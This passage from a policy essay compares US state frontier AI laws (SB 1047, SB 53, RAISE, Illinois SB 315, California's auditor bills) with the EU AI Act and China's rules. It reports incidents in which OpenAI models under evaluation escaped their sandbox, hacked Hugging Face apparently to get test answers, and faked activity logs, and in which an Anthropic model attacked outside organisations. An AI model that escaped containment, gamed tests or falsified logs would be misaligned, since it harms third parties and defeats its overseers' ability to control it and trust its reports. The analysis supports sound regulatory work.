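After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. One of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published its final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. In a passage quoted by Senator Scott Wiener's office, the group wrote that evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown since its draft of March 2025. But it mainly recommended disclosure, putting "a strong emphasis on transparency and reporting", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. It also favored third-party assessments.

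Wiener already had a bill under way, SB 53. The bill dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster when the Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025, so that vote is weak evidence of support for regulating frontier models. In July he added provisions on safety plans and incident reports, based on the group's work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) then proposed annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow.

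By September, amendments meant to address opponents' concerns had removed the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue above which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million, according to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Wiener also agreed to protect fewer whistleblowers. San Francisco Public Press reports that the final wording covers employees in critical safety roles but leaves out freelancers, outside partners and thousands of lower-level staff. The narrower protection matters more without audits. Enforcement now depends on whistleblowers and incident reports, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

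Anthropic supported the bill, but two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

### The two texts compared

The following comparison uses SB 1047 as the Legislature passed it and the signed law as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

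| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care and include a testing procedure | Must describe the developer's own approach, which it then has to follow |
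| Tests before release | Assess whether the model can cause critical harm | No separate duty; publish summaries of any assessments made under the plan |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such duty |
| Unreasonable risk | No release and no internal use | No ban |
| Internal use | Same assessment as for release | Confidential summaries of any risk assessments, normally every three months |
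| Shutdown | Must be able to shut the model down | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; the plan describes how the developer uses third parties |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, if the incident raises the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, mostly for actual death, injury or catastrophe; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of training-compute cost, then 30 percent, after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

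SB 53 therefore dropped every specific testing obligation in SB 1047. Under SB 1047, developers would have had to have a testing procedure that allowed for later modifications, assess each model before using or releasing it, keep records that others could check, and hold back any model that failed. According to the committee's analysis, SB 53 "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

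SB 53 requires testing only indirectly. A large developer must comply with its own published plan, so skipping a pre-release test that the plan promises is a violation. The attorney general does not have to show that anyone was hurt, which makes SB 53's penalties stricter than SB 1047's fines in this one respect. But a company that promises less takes on less legal risk, and it can revise its plan as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Because of the revenue floor, a well-funded company with few sales could also train a model as large as OpenAI's and have to publish only a basic report on it.

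Newsom signed the 2025 law even though it uses the same 10^26 threshold he had criticized and leaves out smaller models, as SB 1047 did. A defender could argue that a crude threshold matters less when the duties are light, but that would mean his real objection to SB 1047 was to its duties.

### SB 53 in 2026

The first accusation came in February, when a watchdog group said OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

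A much bigger test of the law came in July. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off, on a network with no direct route to the internet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that could fetch outside software, and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test OpenAI was running. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reports that about 700 software agents took part.

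OpenAI did not have to report the hack to the state. At a hearing in August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". Three of the law's four types of critical incident require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior. According to KQED, the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because the test was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, and METR found that agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would have had to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

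The July 2025 version of SB 53 counted any loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", which might well have included a break-in at another company. The final version requires death or injury, so the amendments probably excluded break-ins that hurt no one.

The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In September the Midas Project, another watchdog, said OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the accusation is correct, the law allows the state to punish OpenAI for breaking its promise.

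In August, a month after disclosing the hack, OpenAI itself called on California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. According to Fortune, the company wanted the rules to go beyond reporting. It also backed state bills on independent assessments and standards for auditors.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August, served a subpoena in September and sued OpenAI on November 16. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about safety. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. SB 53 itself provides only for fines against developers, and $1 million is a trivial sum for a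 company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

### Did the veto close a window?

Wiener, who was running for Congress, told Mission Local in September 2026 that events had proved the bill's critics wrong and that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He is probably right about the bill's reporting requirement, which counted unrequested autonomous behavior and critical failures of technical controls as incidents if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

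The case that SB 1047 would have prevented the escape is weaker. Its testing duty and its ban on dangerous models did not apply to training or "reasonable evaluation", and the models escaped during an evaluation. Audits might have revealed poor containment beforehand, and the bill's general duty of reasonable care might have led OpenAI to build a better sandbox, but nobody can show that either would have happened. A testing law can also create danger if it requires developers to run risky tests but has few rules for containing them.

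A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047, had it not been vetoed, would "very roughly" have put state AI policy two years ahead. Audits would have started in 2026, and the state would have begun writing rules for them. Instead, METR could investigate the hack only because OpenAI allowed it to, and METR had to agree not to examine whether the company's safeguards had worked.

SB 53 did give California an office that receives incident reports and a statute that legislators can amend, and Wiener was still calling the law strong in July 2026. But politicians can also use an existing law as an excuse. When Mission Local asked about the veto after the hack, Newsom's spokesperson answered that the governor had signed SB 53. This resembles Kingdon's worry that a policy window closes once a problem seems fixed.

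After the veto, California could still pass a law on frontier AI, but the chance to require tests seems to have ended, at least until the hack. In 2024, a bill that required tests and set conditions for release won majorities in both chambers and failed only because the governor vetoed it. In 2025, despite the same author and a more favorable expert report, even an audit of companies' own promises, postponed until 2030, was dropped in negotiations.

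## State laws since 2025: New York, Illinois and California's auditor bills

After California settled for requiring published safety plans in SB 53, New York and Illinois copied most of its text. Illinois added a yearly outside audit, which no other state requires of frontier developers, and California then passed two laws about who may carry out audits. State law has therefore moved toward outside checks on whether companies keep their promises, not toward release gates. New York's legislature passed a release gate in June 2025, but it was removed before the law took effect.

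### New York's RAISE Act

In March 2025, New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. Like SB 1047, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing to train. It also covered smaller models that a developer had trained to imitate a frontier model, which partly addressed Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small models.

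In June the legislature passed an amended version of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). It barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training and evaluation. As in SB 1047, no official had to approve a release. But the attorney general could have sought a court order or a fine of up to $10 million before any harm occurred, whereas SB 1047 allowed fines only after harm or an imminent threat.

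The AI Alliance Association, an industry group, objected that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of their products. The group also predicted that companies would withhold advanced models from New York, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The claim about foresight is true, but it is a weak objection because the bill prohibited only unreasonable risks. When someone else did the harm, the developer was responsible only if that person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable and the developer could have prevented it.

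Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on RAISE. New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then change it through a "chapter amendment". Hochul signed RAISE on December 19, 2025, and the agreed amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the entire earlier text. Much of the new text came from the California law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

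| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Law from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on release | No deployment at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Same | None |
| Internal use | Under the same limit | Same | Summaries of any risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Tests | Plan describes them in detail; records let outsiders repeat them | Same | Plan describes how the developer assesses risks; it publishes summaries |
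| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, but for a narrower set of incidents |
| Maximum fine | 5 percent of training-compute cost, then 15 percent | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The limit on releasing dangerous models is therefore gone. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer now needs only to have a current disclosure statement and pay its share of the program's costs. The statement gives the developer's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, so alarming test results would not prevent a company from filing it.

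The new text also adopts California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, under which OpenAI did not have to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The June 2025 version would probably have covered the break-in, because it counted any autonomous behavior that no user had requested if that behavior was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

New York's law improves on California's in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and creates a developer-funded office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The office may ask for more reporting and publication, but it could hardly use that power to bring back the limit on release.

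### The Illinois audit

The Illinois law began as a placeholder bill, SB 315, that had been idle since April 2025. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed the first of four amendments on May 11, 2026. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 ten days later, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency about auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6.

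Most of the Illinois law follows the California and New York texts. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes what it adds, an audit requirement for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. From January 1, 2028, each must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. A company that passes these thresholds later has 90 days to comply.

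The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following its own published safety plan. In its report, the auditor must list material deviations and the reasons for them, recommend improvements, and assess whether the people in charge of compliance have real authority. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets the unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

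This fills a gap in SB 53, whose enforcement depends on whistleblowers and on companies reporting their own incidents. If a company promises in its plan to test for loss of control before each release, an auditor can ask for the results. But the audits confirm compliance with companies' "own standards", as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it. The auditor does not have to test the model or judge whether the plan is any good, so a company with a modest plan can pass easily. A critical report does not block a release either.

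The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but in the first year it mainly requires developers to file disclosure statements, so nobody will know before 2028 how well the audits work. Auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins points out that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack is an example of the independence problem. METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article reposted by the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

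### California's assessors and auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills meant to create a supply of competent auditors. The first, Senator Jerry McNerney's *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set out how an auditor can become an independent verification organization (IVO). Applicants will submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency will consider each applicant's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending or removing an IVO that falls short. Companies may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment terms can't depend on the IVO's findings.

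The second law, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, applies to auditors more widely. The state must open a public registry by January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must meet rules on independence, and the agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company within a year of auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.

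Neither California law requires developers to hire an assessor or auditor. SB 813 expressly provides that a company need not engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or release a model. California will have licensed assessors and registered auditors, but Illinois is the only state that requires audits of frontier developers.

The 2025 version of SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models immunity from civil suits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Later versions replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. In the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence. This helps anyone a certified model might injure, but it removes most of a developer's reason to volunteer for an audit.

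On August 24, 2026, a month after OpenAI disclosed the hack, amendments removed the bill's state commission on AI safety standards and the instruction to develop minimum standards. They also added the wording that makes audits voluntary. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, welcomed these changes but still opposed the bill. It argued that California should decide which uses of AI need outside verification before regulating the verifiers. It also feared that companies would feel obliged to buy audits to protect themselves in court. OpenAI belongs to the group but had itself backed state bills on independent assessment that month.

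The argument about sequence is reasonable in principle, but legislators have just as often heard that they cannot require audits because there are no qualified auditors. The audits proposed in SB 53 would not have started until 2030 for that reason. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the news site CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step toward a system with "more required or expected audits". Virginia is further behind, as its legislature considered licensing IVOs in 2026 but ordered a study instead.

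### Reverse federalism

Under OpenAI's approach to these laws, which it calls "reverse federalism", large states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard, which Congress then adopts. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, says the matching laws should require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits.

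OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and for almost a year the industry had pressed Congress to stop states from regulating AI at all. Lehane explained the change of approach in May 2026 in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. Congress was deadlocked, and he believed California and New York would regulate AI no matter what the industry did, so the only open question was "what kind" of rules they would pass. He modeled the plan on data privacy, where lobbyists had secured nearly identical laws in many states. He also said that a role for government gives the public confidence in the technology.

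A less flattering explanation is that the laws put little burden on OpenAI, since they create few new liabilities and the fines are small for a company of its size. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode AI, an advocacy group, over its work on SB 53. Encode AI's Nathan Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken both California bills and had got Hochul to bring RAISE close to California's law. But Calvin had also expected OpenAI to fight the Illinois audits, and it endorsed them. The light burden doesn't fully explain that endorsement, because an audit can produce embarrassing findings.

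Under the plan, states would also go no further than the Illinois law. Lehane warns them against "policy creep" and says they should leave highly technical reviews of models to federal experts. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports preempting state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework exists, though it wants that framework to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models.

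Privacy is an awkward precedent for the second half of the plan, since Congress never passed a general privacy law and only state laws exist. But Congress already shows some sign of movement on AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, borrowed most of its duties for frontier developers from the three states before Pritzker had signed SB 315.

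### Federal attempts to stop the states

The industry's first choice had been a moratorium. In 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into a budget reconciliation bill. Negotiators cut the ban to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The ban would have covered rules on nearly every kind of AI system without putting federal safety rules in their place, so people with quite different concerns had reason to oppose it.

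President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered onerous, and threatened the states that had them with the loss of some federal broadband money. The order called for a proposal to Congress for a national framework as well. But a president cannot repeal state laws by order, so courts or Congress would have to displace them. Hochul signed RAISE eight days after the order, and Illinois and California passed their audit laws in 2026.

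### One national rule or several state ones

The usual argument for a single national rule, that companies cannot follow fifty different laws, is so far weak for frontier developers. The three states use the same compute threshold and nearly the same duties, and Latham & Watkins expects that companies already complying in California and New York will need only "modest adjustments" for Illinois, apart from the audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework". The revenue floor exempts startups from most of these duties, though Lehane worries about the burden on them. A patchwork could still develop if more states added their own requirements. Illinois evidently wanted to avoid one within the state, because SB 315 forbids its cities to make their own AI rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's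 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

Lehane's better argument is that the federal government is more competent to test models. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon takes specialists and access to classified information, and no state has as much of either as the federal government. That is a good reason for Congress to set up federal testing, but not much of a reason to stop states from requiring audits in the meantime.

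Advocates of strong rules worry that a national law would lock in the weakest version of them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that Congress should instead follow the version of RAISE that New York's legislature had passed, including its limit on dangerous releases, and let agencies set binding standards. A month later Hochul signed RAISE on terms that replaced most of it with California's approach, so the stronger version did not become law even in New York.

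The case for letting states experiment is that each can correct the others' mistakes, and Illinois did add the audit that California and New York had dropped. But all three laws follow one template, so they vary too little to be much of an experiment. None of them will show whether a release gate is workable, and members of Congress who want evidence on audits will have to wait until 2028.

### Why the states were faster

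No disaster prompted these laws. New York's legislature voted a year before the Hugging Face hack, and Illinois's voted two months before it. In California, the hack came in the middle of the session, but legislators still weakened SB 813 in August.

Ordinary politics explains more. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship in all three states, and a minority could not block a bill the way it can in the U.S. Senate. The Republican leaders of both Illinois chambers still joined as sponsors of SB 315. By then legislators had a tested text to copy and the support of leading developers, so the bill could go from its first amendment to final passage in eighteen days. States also did not have to decide whether federal law would override state law, a question that has held up almost every serious AI bill in Congress.

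These advantages helped mainly with transparency and audits. The legislatures of California and New York both passed release limits, but the governors got rid of them. Lehane told Politico that OpenAI had been particularly successful in working through governors, who worried that their states would lose a share of the AI economy if they had strict laws. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had engineered the governor's decisions.

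## Testing duties in force in the European Union and China

The European Union and China already require AI developers to test their models, and neither requirement followed a disaster. The EU's AI Act requires companies to test the most advanced models for large-scale dangers, but each company judges its own results. In China, a company must pass a test before it opens a chatbot to the public, but the test mostly checks for forbidden content, such as calls to overthrow the state.

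### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal would regulate AI by use, banning a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and setting detailed duties for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications. A model with no particular purpose fit none of its categories.

An EU law needs the agreement of the member governments, meeting in the Council, and the elected European Parliament. The governments had noticed the gap before ChatGPT appeared, and their 2022 drafts included a section on general-purpose AI. They settled their position on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, and left most of the details to later rules. Parliament was still working on its version, and in June 2023 it voted 499 to 28 for a text that would require developers of "foundation models" to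 identify and reduce foreseeable risks, partly through testing.

ChatGPT helped to change the contents of a bill that was already two years old. Goldmann and Plümer found that narratives about AI in Parliament stayed stable in these years, which fits this account. Members could extend the bill without changing their view of AI because most of them already supported its purpose.

The new duties nearly disappeared that autumn, while Parliament and the Council were negotiating the final text. Spain, which chaired the Council, had proposed tiers, with the strictest duties for the most capable models. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper that Reuters obtained, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. They argued that the risks lay in how people apply AI, not in the technology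 itself. Newsom later made a similar argument against SB 1047, and both arguments are equally weak when applied to deliberate misuse. France and Germany also had promising startups to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, and both companies lobbied against the rules. One of Mistral's advisers, Cédric O, had been President Macron's digital minister.

France, Germany and Italy needed only one more government to block the law. An EU law needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, and four governments can block one if they represent more than 35 percent. These three represent about 47 percent. But Parliament's negotiators refused to accept a law without binding duties for the most powerful models. Both sides also wanted to finish before the European elections of June 2024, and no government wanted to be responsible for the collapse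 of a law that the EU had promoted for years as the world's first of its kind.

They reached a deal on December 8, after three days of talks. Developers would have to document all general-purpose models and also test those with "systemic risk." The deal kept the codes that the three governments had wanted, but as a way to comply with binding duties. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

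### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the Act sets four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate each model using protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including documented adversarial testing (red teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, reproduces the text as *Article 55* in its online edition of the Act.

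The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, could significantly affect the EU market and could spread widely. It presumes that a model above the threshold of 10^25 training operations poses such a risk, but the developer can contest this. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This power partly addresses Newsom's objection to size thresholds, because officials can apply the rules to a small model that turns out to be dangerous, though only after they find out about it.

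Article 55 does not specify when the tests must take place. A recital, one of the explanatory clauses that precede the binding text, calls for evaluation "in particular" before a model first goes on the market. The article sets no passing mark, and releases don't need government approval. Until formal European standards exist, developers can demonstrate compliance by following an official code of practice. Those that don't must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

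### What the Code of Practice adds

Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the code over nine months, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, turns the article's general wording into a schedule:

| When | What a company that has signed the code does |
|---|---|
| During development | Runs lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, such as a given amount of training |
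| At least two weeks before release | Confirms its overall safety framework |
| Before release | Completes a full risk assessment, with state-of-the-art tests |
| By the day of release | Gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the model; if the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, an interim report is enough for up to 15 business days |
| After release | Monitors the model, and for its most capable models normally updates the report at least every six months |

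Under the code, the full assessment must include some open-ended testing, meant to find abilities that nobody predicted. The report must include the results of all relevant tests, how the company ran them, and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. These examples can help a regulator spot a badly designed test, which a summary score may hide.

Under the code, the company also defines measurable tiers of capability for each major risk and decides which level of risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in testing. If the risk exceeds that level, the company may not proceed with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. As under SB 1047, the developer sets the standard and judges whether its own model meets it. But the Commission can itself demand changes or a recall, whereas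 California's attorney general would have had to persuade a court.

The requirement for outside testing became weaker as the code was drafted. The first draft, from November 2024, had companies ensure enough independent testing before deployment, "such as by the AI Office", The Decoder reported. The final code requires qualified outside evaluators but allows two exceptions, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes. A company can do without the evaluators if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. It must justify either exception in its report. The second could come up often because qualified evaluators are scarce, and Illinois may face the same shortage when it needs auditors.

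Evaluators who do take part should get more access than an ordinary user. They may receive the model's internal signals, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards. The last is important because safeguards can hide a dangerous ability that a determined attacker would later uncover. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) objects that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The paper notes that evaluators often get limited access and little time, which makes their findings less reliable.

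Even with these gaps, the code is much more demanding than SB 53. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". Most leading developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

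### What changed in 2026

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to a model for testing, and to order a company to reduce a risk. The office can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

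The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with companies as the office's "first tool of choice" and reserves these formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. A regulation in force since August 10 covers practical matters such as how companies give access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

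By then the EU had delayed another large part of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, after companies complained about the burden of EU rules and the technical standards for high-risk systems fell behind schedule. Under the final version, most duties for high-risk uses start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the package was being negotiated, noted that the delay would not directly affect the office's powers over general-purpose models.

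The frontier duties, which seemed the most vulnerable rules in 2023, have therefore taken effect before much of the original bill. One likely reason is that they bind only a few companies, most of them American, while the high-risk rules affect thousands of European firms, which have national governments to speak for them. The frontier duties had also applied for months when the Commission proposed the package, and legislators find it easier to postpone a duty that has not started.

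### The first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*, and developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

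After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

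Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, describes this as the first test of the Act's limits. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on October 9 to discuss models escaping control. In November, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

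Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that in early December the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson publicly confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers have doubted that the Act covers the two incidents, because both happened during tests and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if nothing before release counted. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the case told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

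The Commission's reading fits the article's purpose better, but the exemption is explicit, and the code can't extend the Act. The Commission's case would be easier if the models involved were versions of products already on sale. SB 1047 and SB 53 contain similar exemptions for tests. Legislators wrote them to avoid discouraging testing, but in 2026 the testing itself caused the harm.

The EU has a better reporting rule than California. A company that has signed the EU's code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. An incident like the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI had no duty to report in California, would almost certainly have to be reported in the EU unless the research exemption applied.

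### Is the European system strong enough?

Some of the most pointed criticism of the law comes from its supporters. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wrote it assuming that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, which would leave a small regulator spending its time on models well behind the frontier. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or add tests of capability, and to make the presumption easier for companies to contest.

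The regulator is small. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Agence Europe counts 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff as working on AI safety, a slightly broader category. Lawfare reports that the drafters had asked for 100 people in the safety unit, and that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 outside experts advises the office, which has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Both measures help, but part-time advisers cannot run weeks of tests on every major release.

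With so few staff, the office depends on what companies tell it. Pour Demain, two other organizations, and several researchers and members of Parliament objected in an open letter, summarized in Uuk's newsletter, that the most demanding duties rest on "self-declarations". They want the EU to be able to check test results and training compute figures itself. The office already has the legal power to test a model, so it mainly lacks people and equipment. It is also uncertain whether the office will use this power against a large American company, since the US government has repeatedly attacked EU technology rules.

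Companies, by contrast, object that the paperwork delays products in Europe and that the "state of the art" keeps changing. The second complaint is fair, because a company can't be sure in advance that its tests will satisfy the office. But a fixed list of tests would go out of date within months, and the companies concerned can afford the work. Most of them ran such tests before the law required any.

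### How China's filing system works

China had most of its system in place before ChatGPT was released. A 2018 rule required online services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to complete a security assessment. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, added a government registry. The main regulator was the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content.

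The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023. It and six other agencies issued the final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July, and the measures took effect on August 15, less than nine months after ChatGPT's launch. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and don't cover companies that develop models or use them internally without offering them to the public.

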